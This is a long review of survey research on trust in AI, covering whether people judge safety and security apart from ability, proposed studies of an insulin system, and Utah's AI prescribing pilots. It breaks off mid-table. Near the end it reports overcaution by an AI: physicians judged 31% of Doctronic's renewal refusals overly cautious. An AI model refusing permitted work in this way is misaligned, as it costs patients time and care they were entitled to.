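*Trust in AI and Its Role in the Acceptance of AI Technologies* (Choung, David and Ross, 2022) reports a survey of 640 American adults about "smart technologies". The survey's statements were written to cover benevolence, integrity and competence, but the responses formed only two factors. The six statements about benevolence and integrity formed "human-like trust", which covered caring about users' well-being, telling the truth and keeping commitments. The five statements about working well and being reliable formed "functionality trust". People's scores on the two factors correlated at 0.75.

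Choung and colleagues describe functionality trust as including safety, but none of their 11 statements mentions accidents or attacks. The closest, which they class under human-like trust, is about whether smart technologies are honest and do not abuse the information they have about users. Their earlier study of voice assistants, with 312 students, used four statements about trust, two of them about protecting privacy and keeping personal data safe from abuse. They replaced all four for the larger survey, so their factor analysis could not show whether people judge data protection separately.

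In *The persuasive power of large language models*, Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst (2026) tested the 11 statements again on 403 American adults. Each person read a short description of a new chatbot, rated it and then debated with it. A three-factor model that separated benevolence from integrity fitted hardly better than a model that combined them (CFI of 0.957 against 0.955), and benevolence and integrity correlated at 0.966. Liu and colleagues therefore dropped the three-factor model.

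Benevolence and integrity can still be distinct. Singh and Mayer's bank can be high in one and low in the other, but people who have read one paragraph about a chatbot have little reason to rate them differently. In *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel*, 270 people rated an AI assistant on Reddit, and ability, integrity and benevolence came out as three distinct factors. The study checked this by dividing the average correlation between statements from different groups by the average correlation within groups. In the top row of the six-statement example, this ratio would be 0.32 / 0.64 = 0.5. The highest ratio in the study was 0.676, for ability and integrity, well below the study's limit of 0.90.

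The original three dimensions therefore appear in some questionnaires but not in others. A single study in which safety merged with ability would be equally weak evidence that people never distinguish the two.

The experiment by Liu and colleagues offers stronger evidence of separate judgements than their factor analysis does. They told half the participants that an American company had developed the chatbot and the other half that a Chinese company had. The group told it was Chinese scored the chatbot about a quarter of a standard deviation lower on human-like trust, but the two groups did not differ in functionality trust. Researchers could use the same method for safety by changing only what people know about accidents or attacks.

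### The Chinese scale

Lai, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *Public trust in generative artificial intelligence in China*, started with 14 statements on competence, benevolence, integrity, social and emotional responsiveness, and transparency, none of which was about safety or security. They tried the statements on 127 people, interviewed 68 students and teachers at a high school, and then surveyed 934 people. They used about half of the survey responses for the exploratory analysis and the rest to confirm its results.

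The final scale has ten statements in three groups. "Instrumental trust" covers capability and stable performance, "relational trust" covers care and warmth, and "transparency-grounded trust" covers explanations and sources. The two statements about integrity grouped mainly with competence rather than forming their own factor. Two of the three statements about benevolence also grouped mainly with competence, and Lai and colleagues removed all four. In the American studies, integrity had merged with benevolence instead.

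Interviewees did raise risk. They relied on AI more readily for fiction or drafts than for news or specialised knowledge, and they worried about privacy, copyright and who was accountable for harm. Lai and colleagues classified these concerns as the setting in which people decide whether to rely on AI, rather than as parts of trust. They argue that people need more trust before they act when the stakes are high, which is similar to the role of perceived risk in the 1995 model. This is a reasonable explanation of why someone would check a news story but not a piece of fiction. But only one coder sorted the interviews, and the later survey included no statements about privacy or harm. The lack of a safety factor therefore results from how the researchers classified these concerns rather than from the answers of the 934 respondents.

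The three transparency statements show how wording can create a factor. They all begin "I would trust generative AI tools more if they could", while the other seven statements describe what AI is like or can do. A person who distrusts AI because it gives no sources might strongly agree with the transparency statements and so score high on "trust". When Lai and colleagues analysed the three kinds of trust together, people with higher transparency scores used AI less often and for fewer purposes. These statements may measure a demand for evidence rather than a belief that AI is transparent.

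Lai and colleagues also list a recent scale by Pandey and colleagues for generative AI in higher education, which has a dimension called "dependability and safety". The name combines safety with dependability, which Lee and See would count as performance, so the dimension is not evidence that people distinguish safety from performance.

### Perceived risk as a fourth factor

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI*, come closer to finding a factor for danger. They collected 63 statements from older questionnaires and added nine from interviews and focus groups. They then surveyed 1,546 people in China and the United States, reduced the list to 22 statements and tested it on another 1,426 people. The final model had four factors and fitted well, with a CFI of 0.956 and an RMSEA of 0.055:

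| Factor | What the statements cover | Loadings in the second survey |
|---|---|---|
| Affective trust (6) | Friendship, warmth and emotional support | 0.81 to 0.91 |
| Competence trust (6) | Reliability, performance, speed and trustworthy information | 0.57 to 0.80 |
| Benevolence and integrity (5) | Keeping confidences, listening without judgement and not knowingly hurting the user's organisation | 0.58 to 0.78 |
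| Perceived risk (5) | Deception, underhanded behaviour, suspicious intentions, harmful outcomes and risky interaction | 0.74 to 0.83 |

Perceived risk had correlations, in absolute value, of 0.60 with competence trust, 0.46 with benevolence and integrity, and 0.27 with affective trust. These correlations are far from 1, so perceived risk contains information that the other factors do not.

However, the factor is a poor measure of safety. Only one of its five statements is about harm, and none mentions an attacker. The 1995 model treats deceiving people and behaving in an underhanded way as failures of integrity. The statement that it is "risky to interact with AI" could describe the system or the situation. Sun and colleagues interpret the factor as distrust, a confident negative expectation that they distinguish from a lack of trust.

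All five statements in the perceived risk factor are unfavourable to AI, and all 17 in the other factors are favourable. Even two statements about harm were split, with "AI's actions will have a harmful outcome" in perceived risk and "AI would not knowingly hurt the user's organisation" in benevolence and integrity. Favourable or unfavourable wording may not fully explain this split, because "knowingly" makes the second statement partly about intentions. But if people were making a single judgement about danger, the two statements should have been closer together.

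### The automation scale of Jian and colleagues

Four of the five risk statements in the 2025 questionnaire come from a scale that Jiun-Yin Jian, Ann Bisantz and Colin Drury published in 2000 to measure trust between people and automation. According to *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023), a survey of how researchers measure trust in AI, it is the most frequently used scale of its kind. Seven of its 12 statements are favourable, including one that the system provides security, and five are unfavourable, including one that the system's actions will have a harmful or injurious outcome.

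Jian and colleagues intended the scale to measure trust as a single dimension running from distrust to trust. In 2008, Randall Spain and co-authors found that a model with separate factors for trust and distrust fitted better than a single-factor model. The two factors separate positive statements about the system from negative ones. The statement about security falls under trust, along with those about reliability and integrity, while the statement about harm falls under distrust, along with the one about deception. If people judged safety and security as a single dimension, the statements about security and harm should have fallen under the same factor, although "security" is vague enough that people may understand it as reassurance rather than protection against hackers.

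*To Trust or Distrust Trust Measures* describes a later study of an AI that values property, which also supported two factors. The paper then tested the scale on chatbots and automated vehicles, showing some participants an AI that worked without failures and others an AI that failed. Unlike a survey of general opinions, this design checks whether scores respond to a real difference in performance. But an AI that fails gives people reason to doubt both its ability and its safety, so the comparison cannot separate the two. *Development and validation of a scale assessing perceived trustworthiness* reports that a newer questionnaire, the Trust Scale for the AI Context, has suited AI better than the scale from 2000.

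Many researchers reverse the scores for the unfavourable statements and combine them with the rest. *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* warns that this mixes two factors. A nurse who moderately trusts the insulin system could then get the same total as one who thinks it is reliable but fears it will injure someone.

### Chatbot users' views of safety

Tolsdorf, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Perceptions of Generative AI Conversational Agents*, asked 123 Americans about trust, risk and fairness. To measure trust, they used 11 statements from the Human-Computer Trust Scale, which other researchers had developed for intelligent systems such as Apple's Siri. The answers formed three factors: benevolence, reliability and personal risk. The original scale also had a competence factor, which did not reappear in these answers.

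The three statements about personal risk were these: using chatbots could have negative consequences, people must be cautious with them, and they are risky to interact with. These were the only unfavourable statements about trust, so the result has the same weakness as Sun and colleagues' risk factor. Sun and colleagues' questionnaire also includes the third statement.

To measure risk in more detail, Tolsdorf and colleagues asked how likely chatbots were to produce 13 kinds of bad output. The answers formed three factors:

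- Discrimination, such as harmful stereotypes.
- Offensive language, including threats and encouragement of self-harm.
- Unhelpful output and misinformation, including wrong medical or legal information that causes real harm.

All 13 questions were about bad outputs, so favourable versus unfavourable wording cannot explain why the questions split into three groups. People seem to distinguish between kinds of harm, which a single safety score would combine. For the insulin system, such a score would combine an overdose with an insulting remark.

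Concern about misinformation also correlated more strongly with trust in chatbots' reliability (−0.63) than with concern about offensive language (0.50). This fits the view that people treat harm from wrong answers largely as a problem of ability. But with only 123 people, the difference between the two correlations could be due to chance.

The researchers also sorted people into three groups by their answers. The 42 "Cautious Trusters" trusted chatbots about as much as the 44 "Confident Adopters" but thought that discriminatory, offensive and misleading outputs were more likely. Supporters of a safety dimension would expect this pattern, but it is only suggestive, because the researchers compared the groups on the same scores they had used to form them.

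Tolsdorf and colleagues analysed the statements about trust, risk and fairness separately, so they could not test whether some statements about harm belonged in the same factor as reliability. They also left out malicious uses of AI, because they wanted to ask about things people can observe in a chatbot's answers. This is sensible for a survey of users, but it means the study provides little evidence about security.

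### Eight qualities and one factor

PT-LLM-8, the scale presented in *Development and validation of a scale assessing perceived trustworthiness*, has statements that directly address both harm and data security. It is based on TrustLLM, a framework that divides the trustworthiness of language models into eight aspects, and has one statement for each, except that compliance with the law replaces machine ethics. Users separately rate how far they trust their main language model to avoid harmful or dangerous content (safety) and to handle their data securely and confidentially (privacy).

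Answers from 752 British users formed a single factor. In the exploratory half of the sample, all eight statements had loadings between 0.66 and 0.85, including 0.73 for safety and 0.76 for privacy. A second factor was no stronger than random data might produce. The scale's eight dimensions are therefore a checklist of topics rather than statistically separate factors.

The questionnaire's design made a single factor the likely result, so finding one is not strong evidence that people make one overall judgement. A factor normally needs several statements, and PT-LLM-8 has only one for each quality. In the confirmatory half, the overall factor accounted for only 42% of the variation in answers about safety and 44% for privacy. The rest could be random error or a real opinion about that quality, and a single statement is not enough to tell which.

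The correlations between statements offer some evidence against a joint dimension of safety and security. If people judged safety and data security together, we would expect the safety and privacy statements to be unusually closely correlated, but their correlation was 0.51. Safety correlated more strongly with compliance with the law (0.62) and performing well across topics (0.60), while privacy correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.66) and fairness (0.64).

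Asking more questions about a subject can produce a different result. In *Who Trusts AI with Their Emotions* (2026), a study of people who use language models for emotional support, questions about privacy formed their own group, separate from those about humanlikeness, bias and personalisation. None of the four groups measures ability, so the analysis does not show whether users distinguish privacy from ability. The study also treated privacy as a possible influence on trust, as Toreini and colleagues do with security technologies.

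Some surveys cannot show whether people judge safety and security separately, because their design already assigns both to a dimension of trust. *From tools to thieves* (2025) measured trust with one statement each for ability, benevolence and integrity, and averaged the three answers into an index. The integrity statement was that AI will be "safe and secure to use". Gillespie and colleagues used much the same statement as part of "safe and ethical use", so the same answer can count towards integrity, an older dimension, in one survey and towards a new dimension in another.

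### How wording can create a factor

The risk statements in the questionnaires above were all unfavourable, as were the safety statements of You and colleagues. Even if people judged safety and ability as one thing, a tendency among respondents to agree with any statement could split the favourable and unfavourable statements into two factors.

Suppose nurses' overall opinion of the insulin system accounts for 50% of the variation in their answers to each statement, a general tendency to agree accounts for 12.5%, and random error accounts for the rest. Each influence moves the answers to two favourable statements in the same direction, so the statements correlate at 0.50 + 0.125 = 0.625. The same is true of two unfavourable statements. Once the researcher reverses the scores of the unfavourable statements, the tendency to agree raises the scores of favourable statements and lowers those of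 unfavourable ones, so a favourable and an unfavourable statement correlate at only 0.50 − 0.125 = 0.375.

Factor analysis would find two factors with a correlation of 0.375 / 0.625 = 0.60, even though the nurses in this example have only one opinion. The study by Sun and colleagues found the same correlation between competence trust and perceived risk. A modest tendency to agree would therefore be enough to produce the real result, though the example doesn't prove that wording did produce it.

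A tendency to agree with most statements could also explain why some people seem both to trust and to fear AI. Sun and colleagues sorted their second sample into six profiles, and 3.7% of people scored high on all three kinds of trust and on perceived risk. They interpret this as trust and distrust existing together.

The wording of the statements cannot easily explain everything in that study. Perceived risk was much more closely related to competence than to affective trust, although the statements for both were worded favourably. People who thought AI competent usually saw less danger in it, but those who regarded it as a close friend could still think it deceptive or harmful. This suggests that the content of the statements mattered too, and that people fear something closer to incompetence than to coldness.

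If a questionnaire has favourable and unfavourable statements about every quality, researchers can add a factor for the direction of the wording and check whether a safety factor remains. The statements also need to differ enough from each other. Five paraphrases of "hackers could get in" would form a factor without showing that the risk of hacking mattered to anyone's trust. Liu and colleagues found that two statements about benevolence overlapped in meaning and phrasing, and allowing for this improved the RMSEA of their final model from 0.106 to 0.076.

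### How a general liking can hide one

People who like AI may rate it highly on every quality, whatever they know about it. This would make separate judgements look alike, the opposite of the effect of wording. Suppose ability and safety are separate factors with a correlation of 0.50, as in the first table. If a general liking for AI accounted for a third of the variation in every answer, their apparent correlation would rise to about 0.72.

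PT-LLM-8 is especially prone to this effect. All eight statements are favourable and begin "I trust my primary LLM will", which may lead people to repeat a general opinion. The researchers also excluded anyone who neither used their main model almost daily nor relied on it significantly, so the sample would not have included people who had stopped using a model because they feared for their data.

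However, general liking may reflect how people actually judge trustworthiness. A nurse may have one overall opinion of the insulin system and use it to answer more specific questions, which would mean that the nurse does not judge safety separately. Researchers can distinguish this from careless answering only by giving people a reason to change their opinion of one quality. The "Chinese" label did this for human-like trust, and Malle and Ullman report a similar result for the qualities in their questionnaire.

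### What the questionnaires asked

A factor cannot appear if no one asked about it. The table shows how little the main questionnaires asked about accidents and attacks:

| Questionnaire | Harm or accidents | Attacks or data security |
|---|---|---|
| Choung and colleagues, also used by Liu and colleagues | None | None, though one statement mentions abuse of information |
| Lai and colleagues | None | None |
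| Sun and colleagues, final version | Two statements, in different factors | None about attacks |
| Jian and colleagues | One statement | One statement, on providing "security" |
| PT-LLM-8 | One statement, on harmful content | One statement, on handling data securely |
| Tolsdorf and colleagues | Several, analysed separately from trust | None |

The questionnaires without these statements are not evidence against a safety dimension, and those that found a factor for risk are only weak evidence for one. There is almost no evidence on whether people judge security, in the sense of resistance to attackers, separately, although the case for treating it as a separate property of the systems themselves is stronger than the case for safety.

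### A study that could decide

A better study would ask nurses who already use an insulin system to rate at least six statements about each of five qualities, half of them favourable and half unfavourable. Safety statements would concern accidents, and security statements would concern intruders. For example:

| Quality | Favourable | Unfavourable |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | Its doses suit most patients. | Its doses are often slightly wrong. |
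| Integrity | Its maker reports faults honestly. | Its maker hides faults. |
| Benevolence | Its maker puts patients before sales. | It favours its maker's own insulin. |
| Safety | It stops when a reading is missing. | A rare error could lead it to recommend a lethal dose. |
| Security | Intruders could not change its doses. | A forged letter could change its doses. |

Researchers would compare three models. The first puts the safety and security statements under ability, the second gives them one shared factor, and the third gives safety and security separate factors. All three would account for whether a statement is worded positively or negatively. A fair test would also include a version of the three-dimension model that splits security between ability and benevolence, as Liao and Sundar do. The researchers should publish the models before collecting answers and repeat the analysis with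 new nurses, so that they cannot choose a grouping to suit one sample.

The next step would be an experiment in which groups of nurses read about the same system, but each group learned a different fact about it. One group might learn that its ordinary doses were slightly less accurate than a competitor's, another that a rare combination of readings led to an overdose, and another that attackers had found a new way to alter its doses. The facts would have to be about equally alarming. The last two should also not suggest that the maker had lied or been careless, because that would change opinions of its integrity or benevolence too, as the broken promise did in the experiment by You and colleagues.

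If nurses judge safety separately from ability, news of a rare overdose should lower their safety ratings more than their ability ratings. The researchers would need to test the difference between the two drops directly.

#### Predicting reliance

Even if safety and security proved to be separate factors, adding them to the list would be justified only if they helped predict what nurses do. To test this, the researchers could show nurses a series of recommended doses in a simulated ward and record which ones the nurses accept without checking. They would first predict acceptance from ratings of ability, integrity and benevolence, then add the ratings of safety and security to see whether the prediction improves.

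If adding a safety score to an ability score improves the prediction of reliance, that would not by itself prove that people judge safety separately from ability, because questionnaires measure opinions imperfectly. Suppose that both scores measure a single opinion, which accounts for 70% of the variation in each, and that this opinion would explain 36% of the variation in reliance if measured perfectly. The ability score alone would explain 0.70 × 36%, or about 25%. Adding the safety score would raise this to about 30% even though it measures nothing new, because two imperfect measures of an opinion are better than one.

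To guard against this, the researchers could add an equal number of extra statements about ability and measure how much those improved the prediction. Safety statements would deserve their own score only if they improved it more. The gain of about two percentage points that You and colleagues found from adding safety trust is hard to interpret because their comparison did not include extra statements about performance.

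The simulation should also include both frail and robust patients, assigned at random, so that the researchers can vary the stakes without asking nurses a vague question about risk. A nurse who thinks the system is usually accurate but occasionally dangerous should check its doses mainly for frail patients. If safety ratings predicted this pattern and ability ratings did not, a safety score would help the hospital anticipate when nurses would override the system.

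Nurses who have only seen the system work normally have little basis for judging whether an intruder could control it, so their answers about security may just reflect their opinion of its doses. To check this, the researchers could add a comparison in which half of the nurses receive the results of a real security test before they answer. If security became a separate factor only in that half, it would mean that nurses can judge security separately but need the test results to do so.

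## How the dimensions are measured in medicine, driving and other high-stakes settings

In medicine and driving, researchers mostly measure trustworthiness with the same kinds of ratings they use for chatbots and household robots. Few of these ratings directly concern safety or security. Hospitals and regulators can also test a system, record incidents and ask professionals to review its decisions, and the results may not match the ratings.

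### Experts who use AI

Patients usually encounter medical AI through a doctor or technician whose work they cannot check. Two experiments measured how the AI affects people's opinion of such an expert. Both used the Muenster Epistemic Trustworthiness Inventory, a questionnaire with separate scales for expertise, integrity and benevolence. Expertise corresponds to ability in the 1995 model.

In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*, Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) asked 157 people to plan a semester's courses with an academic adviser in a simulation. The adviser worked alone, asked an AI to check the plan, or worked while an AI monitored automatically. Some advisers overlooked an invalid course. Although everyone received a valid schedule in the end, the advisers' mistakes lowered people's opinion of them, and the AI gained no trust by catching the mistakes.

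Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) later applied the same design to medicine. They asked 166 people to imagine being a patient and showed them a video of a technician scanning a leg for a blood clot. In half the videos, the technician made two mistakes, such as losing sight of the vein. Depending on the video, the technician checked the scan against a reference book, asked an AI to check it, or had an AI monitoring throughout. The AI was never wrong, and every scan ended successfully.

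The table shows the average ratings of expertise in the two experiments, on a scale from 1 to 7:

| How the expert worked | Academic adviser | Ultrasound technician |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 5.87 | 4.61 |
| Asked an AI to check | 5.67 | 4.99 |
| AI monitored automatically | 5.73 | 5.71 |

The ratings of the advisers hardly differed. The technician seemed clearly more expert when an AI was monitoring than in the other two groups. But the technician made the same mistakes in each group, so the 1.1-point difference between the first and last rows cannot reflect scanning skill.

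One possible explanation is that people felt safer with the AI monitoring. In written comments, some participants described the automatic AI as a safeguard, and some took a technician's request for help as a sign of inexperience. The questionnaire had no safety scale, so people who thought the procedure was safer could express this only by rating the technician more highly. Kim and colleagues treat the comments as anecdotal because few people wrote any.

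The technician's mistakes lowered ratings of integrity and benevolence as well as expertise. Losing sight of a vein is weak evidence of whether a technician wishes the patient well, so people may have inferred carelessness or formed a worse opinion of the technician in general. After allowing for these mistakes, the use of AI had a statistically significant effect only on ratings of expertise. It accounted for about 10% of the variation in ratings of expertise, 3% for integrity and 1% for benevolence.

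Kim and colleagues warn against concluding that people value automatic monitoring more when the stakes are higher, because neither study varied the stakes within its setting. The advising study was also interactive, while the medical one used a short video. The researchers found no evidence that mistakes damaged trust more in medicine than in advising. Because every scan in the medical study succeeded, it measured reactions to mistakes caught in time and cannot show how people would rate a technician or an AI that had injured a patient.

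### Warnings about health chatbots

Chatbot makers often warn users that "AI can make mistakes". Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, tested whether more detailed warnings help people who use chatbots for health information. They randomly assigned 500 American adults to five groups. One group saw only the usual disclaimer. The other four also saw cards about the risks of AI, either in general or in health, with or without an explanation of how language models produce such errors. Everyone then viewed the same five health conversations with a chatbot.

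The detailed warnings reduced average trust from 3.13 to 2.73 on a scale from 1 to 5, a fall of 0.45 standard deviations. Warnings about health reduced trust more than general warnings did. Explaining how the errors arise had no statistically significant additional effect.

However, the detailed warnings did not make people more confident about when to rely on a chatbot. Average confidence was 3.85 with them and 3.97 with the disclaimer alone, a difference that could be due to chance. A similar warning on an insulin system might make nurses trust it less without helping them decide which doses to check.

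Although the warnings were about risk, the trust questionnaire had no statement about safety or security. Zhou and colleagues adapted it from McKnight and colleagues' work on legal advice websites. Of its 11 statements, one concerned competence, one honesty and one whether chatbots care about the user's well-being. The other eight measured willingness to rely on chatbots, share information with them or follow their advice. Zhou and colleagues averaged the three statements about competence, honesty and care, so the fall in that average does not show which quality people doubted.

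The study also does not show whether people's trust became more accurate, because Zhou and colleagues did not compare it with the quality of the chatbot's answers, which were the same in every group. Among people who saw only the disclaimer, those who knew less about AI trusted it more. The warnings narrowed this gap, which is some indirect evidence of improvement, but a warning can also scare people away from good advice.

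### Frameworks from healthcare experts

Experts can judge qualities that patients never see. Alelyani (2024), in *Establishing trust in artificial intelligence-driven autonomous healthcare systems*, interviewed 15 people who worked on such systems or in related fields, including doctors, engineers, a lawyer and a patient advocate. The questions followed the NIST list, which includes safety and "secure and resilient" as separate characteristics. The interviews produced a framework with ten dimensions:

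- data quality and data integrity
- model validation and performance
- interpretability and explainability
- clinical relevance and effects on patients
- ethics and fairness
- privacy and security
- collaboration between people and AI
- compliance with regulations
- robustness and reliability
- user experience and acceptance

Safety has no dimension of its own, although Alelyani lists it first among the factors in earlier research. It appears instead under other headings, where experts wanted systems to improve patients' health, handle unusual cases and comply with medical device rules. This fits the view that safety is the purpose of the other requirements, but it could also mean that nobody is clearly responsible for measuring it.

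The framework groups security with privacy, and the experts' comments on the two are about keeping patients' data confidential. But an insulin system could keep every record confidential and still act on a forged letter. The framework also lists what to assess without setting a standard for passing, so two hospitals could use it to assess the same system and reach opposite conclusions.

Goisauf, Cano Abadía and colleagues, in *Trust, Trustworthiness, and the Future of Medical AI*, drew on a two-day workshop with 14 academics from fields including medicine, law and data science. They concluded that trustworthiness is a process involving people, their expertise and their institutions, and that trust ultimately centres on people rather than tools. This supports assessing the hospital and the maker as well as the software, as Singh and Mayer recommend. But the participants also wanted confidence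 that a tool performs as expected, which requires testing the tool.

### Self-driving cars

In *Trustworthiness of AI for autonomous vehicles*, Ho and Goh assess self-driving technology separately from the people behind it. They report on focus groups in Singapore with 56 members of the public and nine academics and technology developers. The public participants wanted the AI to have five qualities: functionality, reliability, helpfulness, controllability and explainability. The first three match the list that McKnight and colleagues made for technology.

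Participants cared greatly about safety, but it came up as part of these five qualities rather than as a separate one. They wanted a car that could call for medical help in an emergency (functionality) and that gave a human a say when an accident was imminent (controllability). Drivers also thought a helpful car would write an accident report, which could settle who was liable.

A quality that makes people feel safe still needs testing, and control is an example. A passenger who can take over may prevent a crash that the AI would have caused, or may cause one by grabbing the wheel. The focus groups could show what people want, but not which outcome is more common.

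The nine experts expected the public to look for similar qualities, and one developer added human-likeness. The developer thought that braking hard or changing lanes abruptly would make an AI seem less trustworthy, even if it could do so without difficulty, because people expect safe drivers to brake gradually. But hard braking is sometimes the safest choice, so a maker that tuned its cars only for passengers' ratings could make them more comfortable and less safe.

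In Goh and Ho's *Trustworthiness of Policymakers, Technology Developers, and Media Organizations*, members of the public discussed these three groups in terms of ability, benevolence and integrity. Participants counted making safe, error-free AI as part of developers' ability, protecting data as part of their benevolence, and rigorous testing as part of their integrity. They also thought that benevolent policymakers would put road users' safety before profit.

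A defender of the three dimensions would divide safety and security in much the same way. However, the researcher who coded the discussions looked first for comments that matched the 1995 model and only then for additional qualities, so a comment about safe AI that fitted ability was unlikely to lead to a new safety dimension. The method still allowed other additions, such as developers' acclaim, which covered their reputation and wealth. Participants reasoned that a wealthy company could keep supporting its technology for years.

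### Whether higher stakes change what people look for

Different qualities may matter in a car than in a chatbot. In *Analyzing Trust in AI*, Fischer and Schellenbach (2026) asked 258 people to rate 17 statements about what they would require before using each technology, such as accurate results, a trustworthy manufacturer or positive test reports.

People demanded more of the car on 14 of the 17 statements. The two technologies did not differ significantly on the other three, which covered limiting the system to relevant data, respectful behaviour and similarity to a human. The higher scores reflect stronger conditions for using the car, although Fischer and Schellenbach at one point describe them as higher ratings of trust in it. Someone who strongly agrees that a car must give reliable results before they will use it may not trust the car at all.

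Fischer and Schellenbach conclude that no single ranking of these qualities fits every AI system. Their results only partly support this, because people demanded more of the car on almost every quality, including ease of use and favourable media coverage, and a general increase does not change the ranking. The exceptions, privacy and respect, could change it, since both would become relatively more important for a chatbot if everything else mattered less. That may explain why Fischer and Schellenbach write that people emphasised privacy and ethics for chatbots, even though the scores on those two statements did not differ significantly between the technologies.

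The study also compares only two technologies. Cars and chatbots differ in familiarity and purpose as well as danger, so the results cannot isolate the effect of the stakes. The study shows that people set stricter conditions for a dangerous machine, but because none of the 17 statements mentions injury or attack, it does not show whether people would treat safety or security as a condition separate from accuracy and reliability.

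### How people arrive at a rating

Ratings are useful to a hospital only if they are related to what the system does. Schlicker and colleagues explain how ratings can diverge from the system's behavior in their Trustworthiness Assessment Model, which adapts psychological theories of how people judge one another's personalities.

The model starts with the system's characteristics, which are everything true of it, such as how often it errs and who made it. Each trustor also has standards, which Schlicker and colleagues compare to a list of requirements. Actual trustworthiness is how well the characteristics meet those standards for a particular task at a particular time. Suppose an AI identifies skin cancer with 95% accuracy on light skin and 80% on dark skin. If a patient with light skin and a patient with dark skin both require 90%, the system meets only the first patient's standard.

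Nobody can observe actual trustworthiness directly, so people infer it from cues. In their minds they tick the requirements they think the system meets, cross out those it fails and leave the rest blank. The completed list is their perceived trustworthiness. Four conditions determine how closely it matches the actual one:

| Condition | What it requires | How it could fail on the ward |
|---|---|---|
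| Relevance | The cue reflects a quality that matters | A nurse judges the system by its polished screen |
| Availability | People have access to the cue | The maker keeps its overdose tests confidential |
| Detection | People notice the cue | The results are in a manual that nobody has time to read |
| Utilisation | People interpret and weigh the cue correctly | A nurse gives one colleague's story more weight than thousands of tests |

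One person's judgement of a system can become a cue for someone else. A certifier's approval may persuade a hospital to buy the system, and the purchase may persuade a nurse to trust it. Relying on earlier judgements saves people from repeating the same tests, but it also spreads mistakes. If the certifier never tested the system against intruders, nurses' confidence in it adds no evidence that it is secure.

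Safety is especially hard to judge from experience because serious errors are rare. If a system recommends a dangerous dose once in 1,000 cases, a nurse has about a 39% chance of seeing at least one in 500 doses. For a system that does so once in 10,000 cases, the chance is about 5%. Most nurses would see none from either system, so they may rate the two as equally safe. Schlicker and colleagues cite evidence that people without expert knowledge tend to make this problem worse by giving a few personal experiences more weight than large-scale tests.

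The model has the same weakness as the ISO definition when used to judge safety. Because it defines actual trustworthiness by the trustor's own standards, a system becomes more trustworthy when the trustor expects less of it. Schlicker and colleagues accept this and point out that lowering standards can be sensible when people expect perfection. To keep low expectations from excusing a dangerous system, an assessor can set the standards before seeing the results and include what patients need as well as what nurses expect.

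### Tests, incident records and Utah's pilots

Each alternative to ratings has limits. Tests can include rare and dangerous situations that would be unethical to try on patients, but they cover only those that someone thought of. Incident records come from real use, but they include only the errors that people notice and report. A ward that records every near miss may look more dangerous than one that records only deaths. The records also need to include how often staff used the system, since five overdoses in 1,000 doses is a much higher rate than five in 100,000.

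Regulators can let an AI treat patients while still protecting them by reducing human oversight in stages. In October 2026, Nolla Health began a pilot in Utah in which an AI prescribes acne treatments from a short list of topical products. According to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026), a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For patients 101 to 500, physicians review the AI's decisions afterwards, and from then on they check a weekly sample.

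The first 100 patients hardly need to trust the AI, because a physician can stop a bad prescription before it reaches them. Later patients face more risk, but the record of earlier decisions gives them better reason to trust the AI. The stages therefore base the level of risk on evidence rather than on general opinion of AI.

A test on 100 patients is too small to rule out rare harm. If a system makes no serious errors in *n* independent cases, its highest plausible error rate at the usual 95% confidence level is about 3/*n*. The true error rate could therefore be up to 3% after 100 patients without a serious error, and up to 0.6% after 500. A rate of 0.6% may be acceptable for a system that recommends acne cream, but an insulin system with that rate could recommend a lethal dose to six patients in every 1,000.

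The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) relaxes certain rules for Nolla for 12 months and includes a safety protocol, but expressly does not endorse the company's AI. A patient who hears only that Utah "approved" the pilot may think the state has certified it as safe. In Schlicker and colleagues' terms, that patient would have noticed a cue but misread it.

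In Utah's earlier pilot, an AI from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions for about 190 common drugs. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* reports that physicians were to review the first 250 patients' cases in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards. Before the pilot, Doctronic said its system matched physicians' treatment plans 99% of the time (Deseret News, 2026).

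Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives the pilot's own figures for the first five months, which were lower but measured something slightly different. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first physician asked for more information, a second one reviewed the case, and at least one of the two supported the renewal 97% of the time. Physicians considered 31% of the AI's refusals overly cautious.

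In 1,000 requests, these rates would mean about 22 renewals that neither physician supported and 87 refusals that physicians thought unnecessary. An unnecessary refusal usually takes up the patient's time, while a wrong renewal could cause injury. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could tune the system to approve more. That would raise its agreement with physicians on refusals but could make the system less safe if some of the additional renewals were wrong, a trade-off that a single agreement figure would not show.

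Agreement with physicians also does not prove that the AI is safe, because the reviewers can miss the same errors as the AI and their verdicts do not show what later happened to the patients. The reviewers also worked for Doctronic, although Utah has begun an independent review. Even so, these figures are more informative than a satisfaction survey. Doctronic's other founder, Matt Pavelle, described repeat use as "off the charts", but patients may return because the service is convenient.

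In April 2026, a month before the results appeared, Utah's medical licensing board called for the pilot to be suspended immediately. The board had learned of the pilot only after it started. The state replied that it thoroughly vets companies' safety plans, and it has since set up a working group with the board.

Both pilots review ordinary cases, which does not measure resistance to attack. An attacker who waited until Nolla's last stage would face only weekly sampling. Doctronic excluded injectable drugs, including insulin, for safety reasons, so a hospital could not simply adopt Doctronic's results or its number of checks.

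### A worked assessment of the insulin system

The following illustration, whose numbers are all invented, combines ratings with objective measures. A hospital sets a standard for each measure before collecting any data. Nurses who have used the system for a month then rate from 1 to 7 how much they agree with one statement about each quality, while testers examine the system and its maker. A real questionnaire would need more than one statement for each quality.

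| Quality | Statement for nurses | Average rating | Objective measure | Standard | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | I expect its dose to keep my patient's glucose in range. | 6.2 | Share of glucose readings in range (70% when staff choose doses unaided) | At least 70% | 76% |
| Integrity | The maker would tell us about a fault. | 5.7 | Known faults that the maker reported within a week | All | 9 of 12 |
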